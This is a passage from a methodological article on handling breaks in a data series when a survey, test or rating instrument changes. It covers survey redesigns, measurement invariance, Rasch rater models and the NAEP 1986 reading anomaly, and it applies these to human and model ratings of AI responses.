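| Share of the unemployed entering it for the first time | 10.0% | 0.62 | 6.2% |
| Share of the unemployed without work for 15 weeks or more | 34.9% | 1.17 | 40.8% |
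| Share of workers who are part-time for economic reasons | 5.3% | 0.81 | 4.3% |
| Share of women in work | 54.1% | 1.02 | 54.9% |

Older men are a small part of the labour force, so even a large change in their unemployment rate hardly affects the average. The old questions annoyed retired people, and interviewers may sometimes have assumed that an older person wasn't looking for work. With the new questionnaire, interviewers recorded that the person was retired and then asked directly whether he or she wanted a job. The factor of 1.69 has a standard error of 0.25, so the true value could be from about 1.2 to 2.2. Polivka and Miller tested 24 overlapping groups, and all five significant changes in unemployment rates were for people aged 55 and over, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

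The rise in re-entrants moved people from one category of unemployment to another, so it couldn't affect the overall rate. The old question asked whether people had started looking for work because they lost or quit a job. Someone who lost a job, stayed at home for a year and then started looking could easily say yes. The new question asked what people were doing just before they began to look. The redesign also counted any job as work experience, rather than only full-time jobs lasting at least two weeks, which turned some first-time entrants into re-entrants. The factor of 1.31 therefore reflects both better measurement of the old category and a broader definition.

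Similar changes could go unnoticed if we look only at the overall share of answers that raters mark as harmful. But checking each kind of answer separately requires a much larger parallel run, as the wide range for older men shows.

The redesign also removed a lot of random error. In a 1991 test, when interviewers asked about occupation afresh each month, 39% of workers appeared to have changed occupation since the previous month. When interviewers instead reminded people of their last answer and asked if it still applied, the figure fell to 7%, in line with separate estimates of the true rate. Reminding raters of their earlier labels might also make them more consistent, but some could repeat a mistake.

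### A question that stayed the same while its meaning changed

Under the official definition, people are on layoff if they are waiting for their employer to call them back. They count as unemployed even if they aren't looking for another job. Most Americans once used the word "layoff" in this sense, but by the late 1980s and early 1990s, most used it to mean permanent job loss. The old questionnaire kept asking about layoff without checking whether people expected to return, so the question came to measure something else.

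The new questionnaire asked people on layoff whether they had a date to return or expected to return within six months. Those who said no went on to the usual questions about looking for work. The share of unemployed men who were on layoff fell by about 7%, but the share for women did not change significantly. Men's unemployment rate hardly changed, probably because most of those who no longer counted as on layoff were looking for work anyway.

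The meaning of "on layoff" had drifted while the form stayed the same, as "helpful" did in the first section's example, so a factor measured in 1994 may be wrong for earlier years. In 1970, more of the people who said they were on layoff really were waiting to go back to their jobs, so reducing the 1970 figure by 7% would probably remove some people who belonged in it. A parallel run of two rating pages has the same limitation, because it shows how raters understand both pages today, and they may have understood the old page differently when they made the original labels.

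### The Dutch crime survey, with and without an overlap

In 2005 Statistics Netherlands replaced its crime questions with a new survey. The old questions were part of a general survey on living conditions, and interviewers asked them face to face. The new survey covered only crime and safety, and interviewers contacted most people by phone. The agency could not afford to run both surveys at the same time. The number of crimes people reported rose sharply while the government was trying to reduce crime, and the agency used a time-series model for the first time to estimate how much of the rise was real.

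Van den Brakel, Smith and Compton (2008) show in *Quality procedures for survey transitions* that the early estimates were unstable. Using a model and data up to 2006, they estimated that the new survey had added 2.4 property offences per 100 people. One more year of data raised the estimate to 3.5. The estimate for all offences moved less, from 4.6 to 4.9.

The order of the questions may explain part of the jump. In the new survey, people answered questions about feeling unsafe, the police and neighbourhood problems before the questions about crime. A similar change in an American experiment also led people to report more crimes. The earlier questions may remind people of crimes they would have forgotten, or lead them to include some that happened too long ago to count.

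The new survey also replaced a separate telephone survey about the police, and this time the two overlapped. In 2005, 61.8% of people who had dealt with the police were satisfied according to the old survey, compared with 52.4% according to the new one. The government ministry that used the figures was concerned enough to keep the old survey going for another year, when the gap was 8.3 points, down from 9.4.

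With the second year of data, the researchers could test whether the measured jump still held a year later. They adjusted the old survey's 2006 result by the 2005 jump and predicted that 54.2% would be satisfied in the new survey. The actual figure was 55.1%, well within the margin of error. They then applied the national jump to each of 25 police regions, and only one prediction was significantly wrong, which is about what chance would produce. This is good evidence that the jump was fairly stable over one year, but not that it would stay stable over ten.

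Part of this jump came from a change in who was surveyed. The old police survey reached only people with a listed telephone number, so it included too few young people and members of ethnic minorities, who tended to have a lower opinion of the police. When the office changed the crime survey again in 2008, it paid for a parallel run with about 6,500 respondents, alongside 19,000 in the regular survey.

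### Changing over gradually

Australia's statistics office moved its labour force interviewers from paper to computers in stages. In October 2003 it switched a randomly chosen 10% of interviewers to the new method. It raised the share to 40% the following February, 70% in June and 100% in August. Starting small limited the new method's effect on the official figures and gave the office time to react if something went wrong. The sample for comparing the two methods grew as more interviewers switched.

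The weakness of this design is that the office assigned interviewers, rather than homes, to each method. An interviewer's habits affect all of their interviews, so the office learns less about the new method from 100 interviews by one person than from 100 by different people. The same applies if a developer assigns each rater to either the old or the new page. Letting each rater use both pages makes the comparison more precise because it cancels out differences between strict and lenient raters, but raters may confuse the two sets of instructions.

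A gradual changeover is less informative if the office doesn't assign the new method at random. Britain's International Passenger Survey moved from paper to tablets one location at a time between September 2017 and April 2018. In *Estimation of Discontinuities from the Introduction of Tablet Based Data Collection*, Smith, van den Brakel and Horsfield (2024) used the time-series model above but let $x_t$ rise from 0 to 1 as the tablets covered a growing share of travellers.

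Before the change, they simulated how large a jump would have to be for the model to detect it. Ten months after the rollout, it would need to be about 4.5% for the number of visits to Britain by overseas residents, but 28% for the number of people moving to Britain. The tablets were also introduced while Brexit was changing travel and migration, so the model couldn't separate the two causes. When the office had to decide whether to adjust its figures, two of the ten series showed a significant jump. It adjusted neither, partly because of Brexit and partly because neither jump remained significant after a correction for testing ten series.

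The latest modernisation of Australia's Labour Force Survey was due to finish at the end of September 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Supplementary Survey methodology changes in the Labour Force Survey* (2026). Under the old system, interviewers asked extra questions every February and August, which affected who responded in those months and how they answered.

Britain's Labour Force Survey has been recovering from a fall in response rates. Since late 2023, the national statistics office has worked to raise them and enlarge the sample. These changes could affect the results even if the questions stay the same, because different people are now answering. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market by integrating survey and administrative data* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes an attempt to measure the effect by linking survey answers to employers' tax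 records. As of late September 2026, the work was still too preliminary for official statistics, and the office was advising people to use administrative data to track changes in employment.

In October 2026, the survey showed 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while payroll records showed 92,000 fewer (EconoTimes, *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily*, 2026). The office said that improvements to the survey had probably raised its growth figures temporarily. The two sources define employees somewhat differently, so they needn't agree exactly. Still, a second source that hasn't changed makes a false jump much easier to notice. A developer's second source might be a log of user complaints, provided that complaints continue to track harmful answers in the same way.

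### Adjusting the old figures

Once an office has estimated a jump, it can convert its old figures to the new level. The simplest way is to add the jump to every old figure. Another is to multiply by the ratio of the new result to the old one during the overlap. For percentages, van den Brakel and colleagues (2008) propose a third method, which makes the adjustment largest near 50% and shrinks it to nothing at 0% and 100%. If $p_t$ is an old share, $p_T$ the share under the old instrument during the overlap and $\Delta$ the jump, the adjusted share is

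$$p_t + \Delta \frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{p_T(1-p_T)}$$

Suppose that, during an overlap, raters mark 20% of answers as harmful on the old page and 25% on the new one. The three methods would adjust older batches as follows:

| Old share | Add the jump | Multiply by the ratio | Scale the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9% | 5% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 55% | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| 90% | 95% | 112.5% | 92.8% |

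All three methods give the same result for a batch like the one in the overlap but different results for other batches, and multiplying can even produce an impossible value. The overlap can't show which method is right for those other batches. Each method also assumes that the jump follows the same rule in every period, which becomes harder to defend the further back the office goes.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics chose not to revise its official series for the 1994 redesign. Instead, Polivka and Miller published adjustment factors for anyone who wanted to compare figures from before and after it. This kept the original record intact and didn't commit the agency to assuming that the 1994 jump also applied to 1970. But users have to adjust the data themselves and may produce conflicting versions, even though the agency knows the data best. A developer could likewise keep the original labels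 and publish any adjustment separately.

Even good adjustment factors have limited uses. Polivka and Miller describe reweighting each person in the survey so that the totals match the new method, but they advise against using those weights for anything except the totals. Similarly, if a developer of a feedback dataset knows that the new page raises the share of harmful labels from 20% to 25%, it can correct a chart of that share, but it still doesn't know which of the old labels would have changed. Training a safety classifier depends on the individual labels, so correcting the chart may not improve the training data.

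## How can one test whether two instruments measure the same thing?

A parallel run shows how far an average moves when the instrument changes. It doesn't show whether raters are still judging the same quality, because changes that cancel out can leave the average stable. Psychologists who write questionnaires have a standard set of tests for measurement invariance, which they use to check, for example, whether a depression scale works the same way for men and women.

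### The definition and the model

Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, give the usual definition. If $Y$ is a rating, $\eta$ the construct and $G$ the group, invariance means that

$$P(Y \mid \eta, G) = P(Y \mid \eta)$$

Here $G$ is the rating instrument, meaning the page the rater used. If two pages measure the same thing, equally good responses should get the same distribution of ratings on both. Average ratings can still differ, since raters on the new page should give higher ratings if they happened to get better responses.

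Nobody can observe $\eta$ directly, so researchers infer it from several ratings of the same thing, usually with a factor model:

$$y_{jg} = \nu_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta + \varepsilon_{jg}$$

Here $j$ is a rating dimension, such as accuracy or clarity, and $g$ is the instrument. The intercept $\nu$ is the average rating for a response whose construct value is zero. The loading $\lambda$ is how much the rating rises when the construct rises by one unit, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. If ratings of accuracy and clarity tend to rise and fall together, the model attributes this to the construct $\eta$.

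The survey model in the first section had a single bias for each instrument. This model has a separate bias for each dimension, and a new page can also change how sensitive ratings are to real differences in quality.

### Four levels of invariance

Researchers usually test for invariance in steps. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig et al., 2023) reviews what each step allows. Each level in this table keeps the restrictions of the levels above it.

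| Level | What must be equal | What one can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which ratings belong to which construct | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Loadings | Relationships, such as how quality varies with length |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Averages of the construct |
| Strict | Error variances | Averages of the construct, with equal precision |

A researcher first fits the model to both groups without requiring any parameters to match. The researcher then refits it with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts as well, and finally with equal error variances too. Each restriction tends to worsen the fit, so the researcher checks by how much.

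Researchers can check this with a chi-square test, but with large samples it rejects models over trivial differences. Many therefore use the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the model fits than one in which the ratings are unrelated. If the CFI falls by more than about 0.01, they conclude that the restriction doesn't hold. The cut-off is a convention, and some researchers use a looser one.

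Full invariance is rare in survey data. If only one or two items violate it, a researcher can let their loadings or intercepts differ between groups and keep the rest equal. This is called partial invariance, and it usually requires at least two items with equal loadings and intercepts. Leitgöb and colleagues cite studies that found two items too few, but also a later simulation in which partial invariance worked well under various conditions.

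Newer methods don't require exact equality. One Bayesian approach assumes all the differences are small, while a method called alignment assumes most are negligible and a few may be large. Both could help a developer with a dozen versions of a rating page, since exact equality would almost certainly not hold across all of them.

### An invented example

Suppose raters score responses from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity, harmlessness and completeness, and all four loadings are 1. A new interface displays tables properly, which raises the intercept for clarity by 0.8 and changes nothing else. For responses of the same average quality, the ratings are:

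| Interface | Accuracy | Clarity | Harmlessness | Completeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| New | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Metric invariance holds because the loadings match. Scalar invariance fails because only the clarity rating rose, whereas a real rise in quality would have raised all four ratings equally. If the developer then lets the clarity intercept differ, the estimated quality stays the same, because the other three dimensions show no change. A developer who looked only at the average would instead conclude that quality had risen by 0.2.

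Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, which means that responses of equal quality get different ratings on one item depending on the instrument. It is uniform if only the intercept changes, as here. It would be non-uniform if the new page had instead raised the loading for clarity from 1 to 1.5. The clarity rating of a response one unit above average would then rise from 4 to 4.5, and that of a response one unit below average would drop from 2 to 1.5. The average clarity rating would stay the same, so a developer who checked only averages would miss the change.

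The numbers in the table also have a second explanation. The averages would be exactly the same if quality had risen by 0.2 and the new page had added 0.6 to clarity and taken 0.2 off each of the other three dimensions. Researchers usually prefer the first explanation because it requires only one dimension to have changed, but this is an assumption, and it would lead them to the wrong answer if a redesign affected most of the dimensions.

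Developers can often avoid this assumption by showing the same responses on both pages. The quality of a stored response can't change, which rules out the second explanation. Survey researchers can seldom do this, since a person who answers the same questions twice may remember the first answers or have changed in the meantime.

### What happened when surveys changed mode

The nearest parallel to a new rating page is a survey that moves from interviews to the web. *Measurement equivalence in mixed mode surveys* (Hox, De Leeuw and Zijlmans, 2015) studied a Dutch panel survey on family life that had relied on face-to-face interviews. In the survey's third round, 55% of people answered online, 27% by phone and 18% in person. The paper tested 14 sets of questions, most with four or five items, on topics such as loneliness and parenting.

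By their count, seven sets reached scalar invariance, most of them only partially. Three reached metric invariance and three only configural. In the last set, the questions didn't all measure the same construct. If feedback data followed the same pattern, a developer could compare averages across the two instruments for about half of its measures, and often only after allowing for an item that worked differently on each.

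People had not been assigned to a mode at random, and older people were more likely to answer by phone or in person. Hox and colleagues therefore adjusted for age, gender, education and earlier answers. For a set of questions about parents' obligations, the adjustment raised the result from configural to full scalar invariance, so the apparent difference between modes came from differences in who answered. But most sets of questions improved little or not at all.

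Some of the failures were small. The housework questions, for example, failed the metric test even though their loadings in the three modes were almost proportional (correlations above 0.99). Hox and colleagues think pooling such data can be defensible, but only if researchers estimate the distortion and show that the effects they care about are clearly larger.

Klausch, Hox and Schouten (2013), in *Measurement Effects of Survey Mode on the Equivalence of Attitudinal Rating Scale*, have stronger evidence because they randomly assigned people to face-to-face, phone, paper or web versions of a Dutch crime survey. Answers given to an interviewer differed systematically from answers people filled in themselves, in both bias and the amount of random error. Paper and web gave equivalent results, and so did phone and face-to-face. A new layout for the same text may do less harm than a change in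 how raters take in the material or who is watching, though none of these surveys involved rating AI responses.

Klausch and colleagues also conclude that the mode mostly affects several questions equally. This is a problem for the tests, because they can't detect a shift that all the questions share. In symbols,

$$\nu_j + \lambda_j(\eta + c) = (\nu_j + \lambda_j c) + \lambda_j \eta$$

The ratings are the same whether the construct has risen by $c$, as on the left, or has stayed the same while every intercept has risen by $c$ times its loading, as on the right. If the interface in the example had added 0.8 to all four dimensions, scalar invariance would have held perfectly, and the model's estimate of quality would have risen by a large amount.

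A British study may have found such a shift. *Measurement Equivalence in Sequential Mixed-Mode Surveys* (Sakshaug, Cernat and colleagues, 2021) tested seven sets of questions that 7,707 young adults had answered online, by phone or in person. Six reached full scalar invariance. The seventh, about leisure activities, failed when its CFI fell from 0.925 to 0.882. The CFI rose back to 0.919 when the researchers let three parameters differ for people who had answered online.

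Even so, average scores differed between modes on five of the seven sets. On questions about psychological distress, for example, people gave less flattering answers online than by phone or in person. Different people answered in each mode, so some of the gap could reflect real differences between the groups. But the researchers had adjusted for this using data from seven earlier rounds, and they suspect most of the gap comes from how people answered.

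After the scalar invariance test, a developer should therefore also test whether the construct's average is the same under both instruments. If raters judged the same responses with both instruments, or the developer randomly split the responses between them, any difference beyond chance comes from the instrument. If the two sets of responses differ in some other way, passing every invariance test doesn't rule out a general shift in leniency.

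### Labels with only two values

Tse and colleagues show that strict invariance is necessary for averages of raw categorical ratings, although Leitgöb and Hox both repeat the usual advice that it is optional. Tse and colleagues also show that two-category labels need extra care even with a factor model. Such labels include many safety labels ("safe" or "unsafe") and forced choices between two responses.

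Random error doesn't average out when raters have to choose a category. Suppose a rater marks a response as harmful if it seems to score above 1.5 on some internal scale. True harmfulness averages 0 across the dataset, with a variance of 1. If the rater's random error has a variance of 0.25, the rater will mark 9% of responses as harmful. If a more confusing rating page raises the error variance to 1, the share rises to 14%, although the responses and the threshold are the same. The extra error moves more responses above the threshold than below it, because most responses start below it. If the threshold were 0, the two effects would cancel and the share would stay at 50%.

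Tse and colleagues simulated two groups with the same true average, but gave three of the items 2.25 times as much error variance in one group. Comparing raw averages on two-category items showed a false difference in up to 18% of tests, when the rate should have been 5%. When the true averages did differ, in the opposite direction to the bias, the chance of detecting the difference fell from 73% to 28%.

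For ratings with three or more categories, a developer can compare estimates of the construct instead of raw averages, as long as the loadings and the thresholds between categories match across instruments. If we know how far apart two thresholds are, we can work out both the average and the spread from the shares of ratings below, between and above them. A two-category label has one threshold and gives only one share, so a higher share of "unsafe" labels could mean a higher average or a different amount of noise. For these labels, the error variances therefore have to match too, or the model has to allow correctly for the items where they don't. In one study, the software failed to reach a solution about half the time when all the error variances were left free for two-category items.

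A developer who collapses a four-point harm scale into "safe" and "unsafe", as the AIMS researchers did, should keep the original ratings, because they would later help to tell whether a change in the results came from a noisier rating page or from more harmful responses.

### Comparing single responses

Scalar invariance allows a developer to compare averages, but training data consist of individual labels. In *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026), the question is whether two people with the same test score, but from different groups, have the same expected level of the trait. In general they don't, even if the test works identically in both groups. When the scores are equally reliable in both groups, the gap is

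$$\kappa(1 - \omega)$$

where $\kappa$ is the difference between the group averages and $\omega$ is the reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects the construct.

For instance, suppose the responses in a new batch are on average half a standard deviation better than those in an old batch, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.7. If an old and a new response have the same score, the new one is probably better by 0.5 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.15 standard deviations. This is because an unreliable score should move our estimate only part of the way from the batch average, and the new batch has a higher average. With a reliability of 0.4, which is plausible for a single rating, the gap would be 0.3 standard deviations. So even if an instrument passes every test, equal scores from different batches are not quite equal evidence of quality.

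### Responses instead of people

People fill in a depression questionnaire about themselves, but in feedback data a rater fills in the form about a response. To apply the tests, we can treat each response as a survey respondent, and either the rating dimensions or the raters as the survey's questions.

If we use rating dimensions, we need at least four to test whether the model fits. With three, we have to estimate six unknowns (three loadings and three error variances) from six numbers (three variances and three covariances). The model can then nearly always fit the data exactly, so a good fit is not evidence that the model is correct. With four dimensions, there are ten numbers and eight unknowns, which allows a limited test. Hox and colleagues recommend designing scales with more than four or five items if a change of mode is likely, so that researchers can drop a problematic item.

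The dimensions must also reflect a single construct. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, tested this on a public OpenAI dataset in which 15 raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. A single-construct model fitted almost perfectly on the comparative fit index (CFI), but another measure showed poor fit for some of the systems. The overall rating was supposed to take the other three into account, which probably improved the fit.

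Harmlessness may fit less easily with the other dimensions, because a refusal can be completely harmless but very incomplete. Ratings of harmlessness and completeness may therefore move in opposite directions, which the invented example assumed would not happen. With real data, the four dimensions might fail even the configural test, and a developer would then need several separate questions about harmlessness alone.

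The four ratings may also move together because of the rater. Someone who likes a response may give it high marks on every dimension, which psychologists call a halo effect. If one person supplies all four ratings, the model's estimate of the response's quality may instead reflect this general impression. Having different people rate different dimensions would reduce the problem, but it costs more.

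Using raters in place of questions requires the same people to judge many of the same responses with both instruments. Crowdsourcing projects seldom meet this requirement, because each person usually rates a small set of responses that differs from other people's.

These methods don't work on a dataset with one preference vote per pair, such as the Helpful-Harmless data, because there is no second judgment of the same pair to compare with the vote. If the win rate changes, the developer can't tell from the votes whether raters have started to value something else. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, testing whether raters interpret a criterion differently requires, at a minimum, information about who gave each rating and several items for each construct. A developer could collect several items by asking which response is more accurate, which is clearer and which is more complete, as well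 as which is better.

### Modelling each rater

Item response theory offers a related approach that copes better with patchy data. Its models came from educational testing, where researchers needed to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. One version, the many-facet Rasch model, adds a term for the person doing the marking:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{category } k)}{\Pr(\text{category } k-1)} = q_n - (d_i + s_j + t_k)$$

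The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives response $n$ category $k$ on item $i$ rather than the category just below. These log-odds rise with the response's level on the construct, $q_n$, and fall with the item's difficulty, $d_i$, the rater's severity, $s_j$, and the category's threshold, $t_k$. For example, if a yes-or-no item has a difficulty and threshold of zero and the response is at $q = 1$, a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 will say yes 82% of the time, and a severe rater with a severity of +0.5 will say yes 62% of the time.

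Raters don't all have to judge the same responses, but their assignments must overlap. If one group of raters scores only responses that nobody else has scored, the model can't separate the raters' severity from the quality of the responses. A developer would have this problem if it launched a new page with new raters and new responses at the same time.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied such a model to the OpenAI summaries, which came from 19 sources, including language models and human writers. They found some lenient raters, some severe ones, and one severe rater who also kept to the middle of the scale. By raw averages, a conventionally trained model called T5 ranked first among the models, and the best model trained on human feedback ranked third. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked first and second overall, ahead of the summaries written by people.

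The new ranking needs confirmation, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a rater who is severe with everything should lower every average by a similar amount. The researchers fitted a separate model for each source because they couldn't estimate a joint one. If nothing ties those models together, it is hard to tell whether raters were unusually severe towards one source's summaries or those summaries were worse.

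To test a new instrument, a developer could add a term for the instrument to the equation, plus one for each combination of instrument and item. The instrument term would capture a general change in leniency, provided that some responses were rated under both instruments or the developer assigned responses to instruments at random. The combination terms would show whether ratings on particular items, such as clarity, had changed more than the rest. This is the Rasch version of testing for differential item functioning.

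### When agreement hides a difference

The largest example of Rasch modelling on labelled text is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments. They rated each comment on ten items, which range from whether it is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. The Rasch model combines these ratings into a single score that adjusts for the severity of each rater.

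Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave the same questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and compared the scale implied by their ratings with the scale from human ratings. The two scales ranked about 6,000 comments very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92. However, the models had a much higher threshold than people for endorsing the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, relative to the milder items. Switching from people to models could therefore change the share of comments marked as violent even though the ranking hardly changed, so the high correlation doesn't prove that models can replace people.

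The models also varied in severity. Across 33 models, those that scored higher on a general index of ability were generally less likely to label a comment hateful (a correlation of 0.52). Upgrading a model that produces safety labels can therefore lower the share of comments labeled harmful, even if the prompt stays the same.

On a working five-point scale, each step up should require a more extreme comment than the last. In the models' ratings, the steps were out of order for the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, even though the models agreed well with one another on violence (an alpha of 0.76). High agreement is therefore poor evidence that a rating scale works. Yet *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) found, through interviews and a literature review, that annotation teams consistently use agreement as their main measure of quality.

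The score in the corpus adjusts for raters who are severe or lenient towards everything, but not for a rater who is lenient only about insults to certain groups. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) handles this by fitting a separate Rasch model to the comments about each of eight social groups, which gives each rater eight severity scores. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) examines how ratings in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus vary with the rater's racial identity. It describes this grouping as a coarse proxy that doesn't show whether a rater belongs to the group that a comment attacks.

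Factor models can test for similar differences between groups of raters. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) compared hate speech ratings by older and younger people, and by people with different personalities, and found that strict invariance failed. This alone doesn't show that the groups understand hate speech differently, because strict invariance also fails if one group is merely less consistent. But it suggests that if a new interface attracts younger raters, the ratings could change even when the interface itself has no effect.

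### Is invariance really necessary?

Some psychometricians deny that a valid comparison requires invariance. In their view, an item that behaves differently in two groups is just an interaction, and averages can be meaningful despite interactions. For example, doctors report the average effect of a drug even if it helps some patients more than others. These critics also object to partial invariance, because letting an item differ between groups removes it from the comparison and so changes what the scale measures.

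In the invented example, the adjusted comparison uses accuracy, harmlessness and completeness but leaves out clarity. If users will also see the new page, the rise of 0.2 reflects a real gain in clarity for them. But it would still mislead a developer who wants to know whether the model has improved, because the responses are no better than before. Whether to adjust therefore depends on what one wants to know, and the statistical test can't settle that.

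A second dispute is over whether invariance tests raise false alarms. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) argue in *Against the Mainstream* that the tests fail for arithmetic reasons when groups have very different averages on a scale with fixed ends. Suppose a new model is a full point better on everything, but its predecessor already scored 6.5 out of 7 for accuracy. The accuracy score can rise by only half a point while the coverage score rises by one, so accuracy will seem to have become a harsher item. This could easily happen with feedback data, since raters of the OpenAI summaries gave many sevens, especially for accuracy and coherence.

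*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, 2023) responds to an earlier version of this critique by arguing that factor models for ordered categories already handle such limits. These models treat the top category as everything above a threshold, which should help unless nearly all ratings are at the top. Rating the same responses on both pages is a simpler remedy, because it removes most of the difference in averages.

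Welzel and his co-authors proposed instead judging comparability by whether a measure relates to other things as theory predicts. A developer might similarly argue that old and new labels are comparable because both predict user satisfaction. Meuleman and colleagues object that this test already assumes the measurements are comparable. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* supports them with simulations and survey data in which systematic bias affects such relationships. Bias can also distort a comparison of averages without changing any correlations, as it would if a new rating page made every rater more lenient by the same amount.

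Welzel's side has a better point about which constructs the tests suit. A factor model assumes that the construct causes the ratings, as depression causes both poor sleep and low mood. Other constructs are combinations of their parts, as a school average combines marks in different subjects, and the parts needn't be correlated. Meuleman and colleagues say that Welzel hasn't justified treating the values in cross-cultural surveys this way. But this view seems at least partly right for the overall quality of an AI response, since an answer can be accurate but badly written. The tests are therefore more convincing for something narrow, like clarity measured with several questions, than for "helpfulness" as a whole.

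Two instruments can also pass the tests while measuring different things, because equal loadings and intercepts show only that the ratings have the same statistical structure. Suppose that on the old page, the ratings for accuracy, completeness and clarity rise together because raters notice good content. On a new page with reasoning traces, they might rise together because a confident tone impresses raters, and the two sets of ratings could still look identical.

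To test whether two instruments measure the same thing, a developer needs evidence beyond the ratings. Leitgöb and colleagues describe web probing, in which survey respondents answer a question and then an open-ended one about how they understood it. A developer could ask a sample of raters who used each instrument what "helpful" meant to them and which part of the response decided their rating.

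## How are results from an old and a new test put on one scale?

Two instruments can measure the same quality and still give different numbers, so test makers often have to convert results from a new version of a test to the old version's scale. They call this linking. Much of their caution about linking comes from an American reading test that produced implausible results in 1986.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

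The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American pupils since 1969 to track changes in achievement. In 1986, 9- and 17-year-olds scored far lower in reading than the same age groups had in 1984. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reports that NAEP's director didn't believe the figures, reasoning that the whole country would have noticed a real fall of that size.

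Other evidence pointed to a fault in the test. The reading scores of 13-year-olds looked normal, as did scores in other subjects, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar fall. NAEP staff considered whether the Challenger space shuttle explosion, which happened on a testing day, had upset the pupils. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They couldn't rule out changes in how NAEP gave the test, but had no data to estimate their effect.

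The US Education Department then appointed a panel of 15 experts. According to Education Week's *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, the panel found that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more background questions. Scores were also more spread out than in 1984, and most of the panel thought the changes had mainly hurt weaker readers.

Jeanne Chall, a reading researcher at Harvard, disagreed. She argued that the decline was real and that schools' move away from phonics may have harmed weaker 9-year-olds. The panel's chairman replied that curricula don't change that fast.

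To settle the matter, NAEP gave pupils both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test in 1988. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) then re-analysed the 1986 results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. Rothman (1990) reports in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that they found reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and had recovered by 1988. The rest of the apparent fall in scores probably arose because the 1984 questions appeared in a different context in 1986.

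On this evidence, Chall was right that there was a decline, but most of the drop she was trying to explain did not happen. The quick recovery is also evidence against a lasting effect of new teaching methods. Still, Zwick and colleagues wrote that the results were "not fully understood", and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its published trends.

The change may also have affected the age groups differently. The original results showed 13-year-olds improving slightly, whereas the re-analysis showed them declining slightly. If both are right, the new context slightly raised 13-year-olds' scores while lowering everyone else's, so a single correction for all ages would have been wrong.

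Zwick and colleagues advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP followed this advice by splitting its programme into a trend test with fixed booklets and procedures and a main test that could change (Kolen, *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*). Pupils still take the trend test on paper, and many of its questions date from the 1970s (Carrillo, 2026, *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math*).

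A test that never changes can miss progress in material that schools have only recently begun to teach. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (Shepard, 2022) therefore recommends small, frequent revisions to the main test, which keep neighbouring versions similar enough to compare. Sometimes the content changes too much for the results to be compared. When NAEP rewrote its science test in 2009, its governing board started a new series instead of linking the results to the old one.

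### Anchor items and equivalent groups

If this year's pupils score lower on a new test than last year's did on the old one, either the pupils are weaker or the test is harder. To tell which, test makers keep either the questions or the pupils the same.

Anchor items are questions that appear in both the old and the new test. Suppose last year's pupils got 60% of them right and this year's got 63%. If these questions are as hard as before, this year's pupils are better, and any further difference between the two tests' results must come from the questions they don't share. The main NAEP test usually repeats 70–80% of its questions from one round to the next. In 1986 this method failed because the repeated questions had apparently changed in difficulty, even though their wording was the same.

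The alternative is a parallel run in which the test maker assigns pupils to the two tests at random, which makes the groups randomly equivalent. The test maker then converts the new scores so that they have the same mean and standard deviation as the old ones:

$$x = Ay + B, \qquad A = \frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_D}, \qquad B = \mu_P - A\mu_D$$

Here $y$ is a score on the new digital test, $x$ is the equivalent score on the old paper test, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group.

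In an invented example, the paper group has a mean of 240 and a standard deviation of 36, and the digital group has a mean of 235 and a standard deviation of 38. This makes $A$ about 0.947 and $B$ about 17.4. A pupil who scores 254 on the digital test is half a standard deviation above the digital mean, so the equivalent paper score is half a standard deviation above the paper mean, or 258.

| Digital score | Distance from the digital mean | Equivalent paper score | Adjustment |
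|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | −1.5 standard deviations | 186 | +8 |
| 235 | 0 | 240 | +5 |
| 254 | +0.5 | 258 | +4 |
| 330 | +2.5 | 330 | 0 |

Adding the five-point difference in means to every score would have given weak pupils too little and strong pupils too much.

The formula can convert between any two sets of numbers, even unrelated ones such as reading scores and shoe sizes. A successful conversion therefore doesn't show that two tests measure the same thing, which is why the invariance tests in the previous section come first.

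### Linking error

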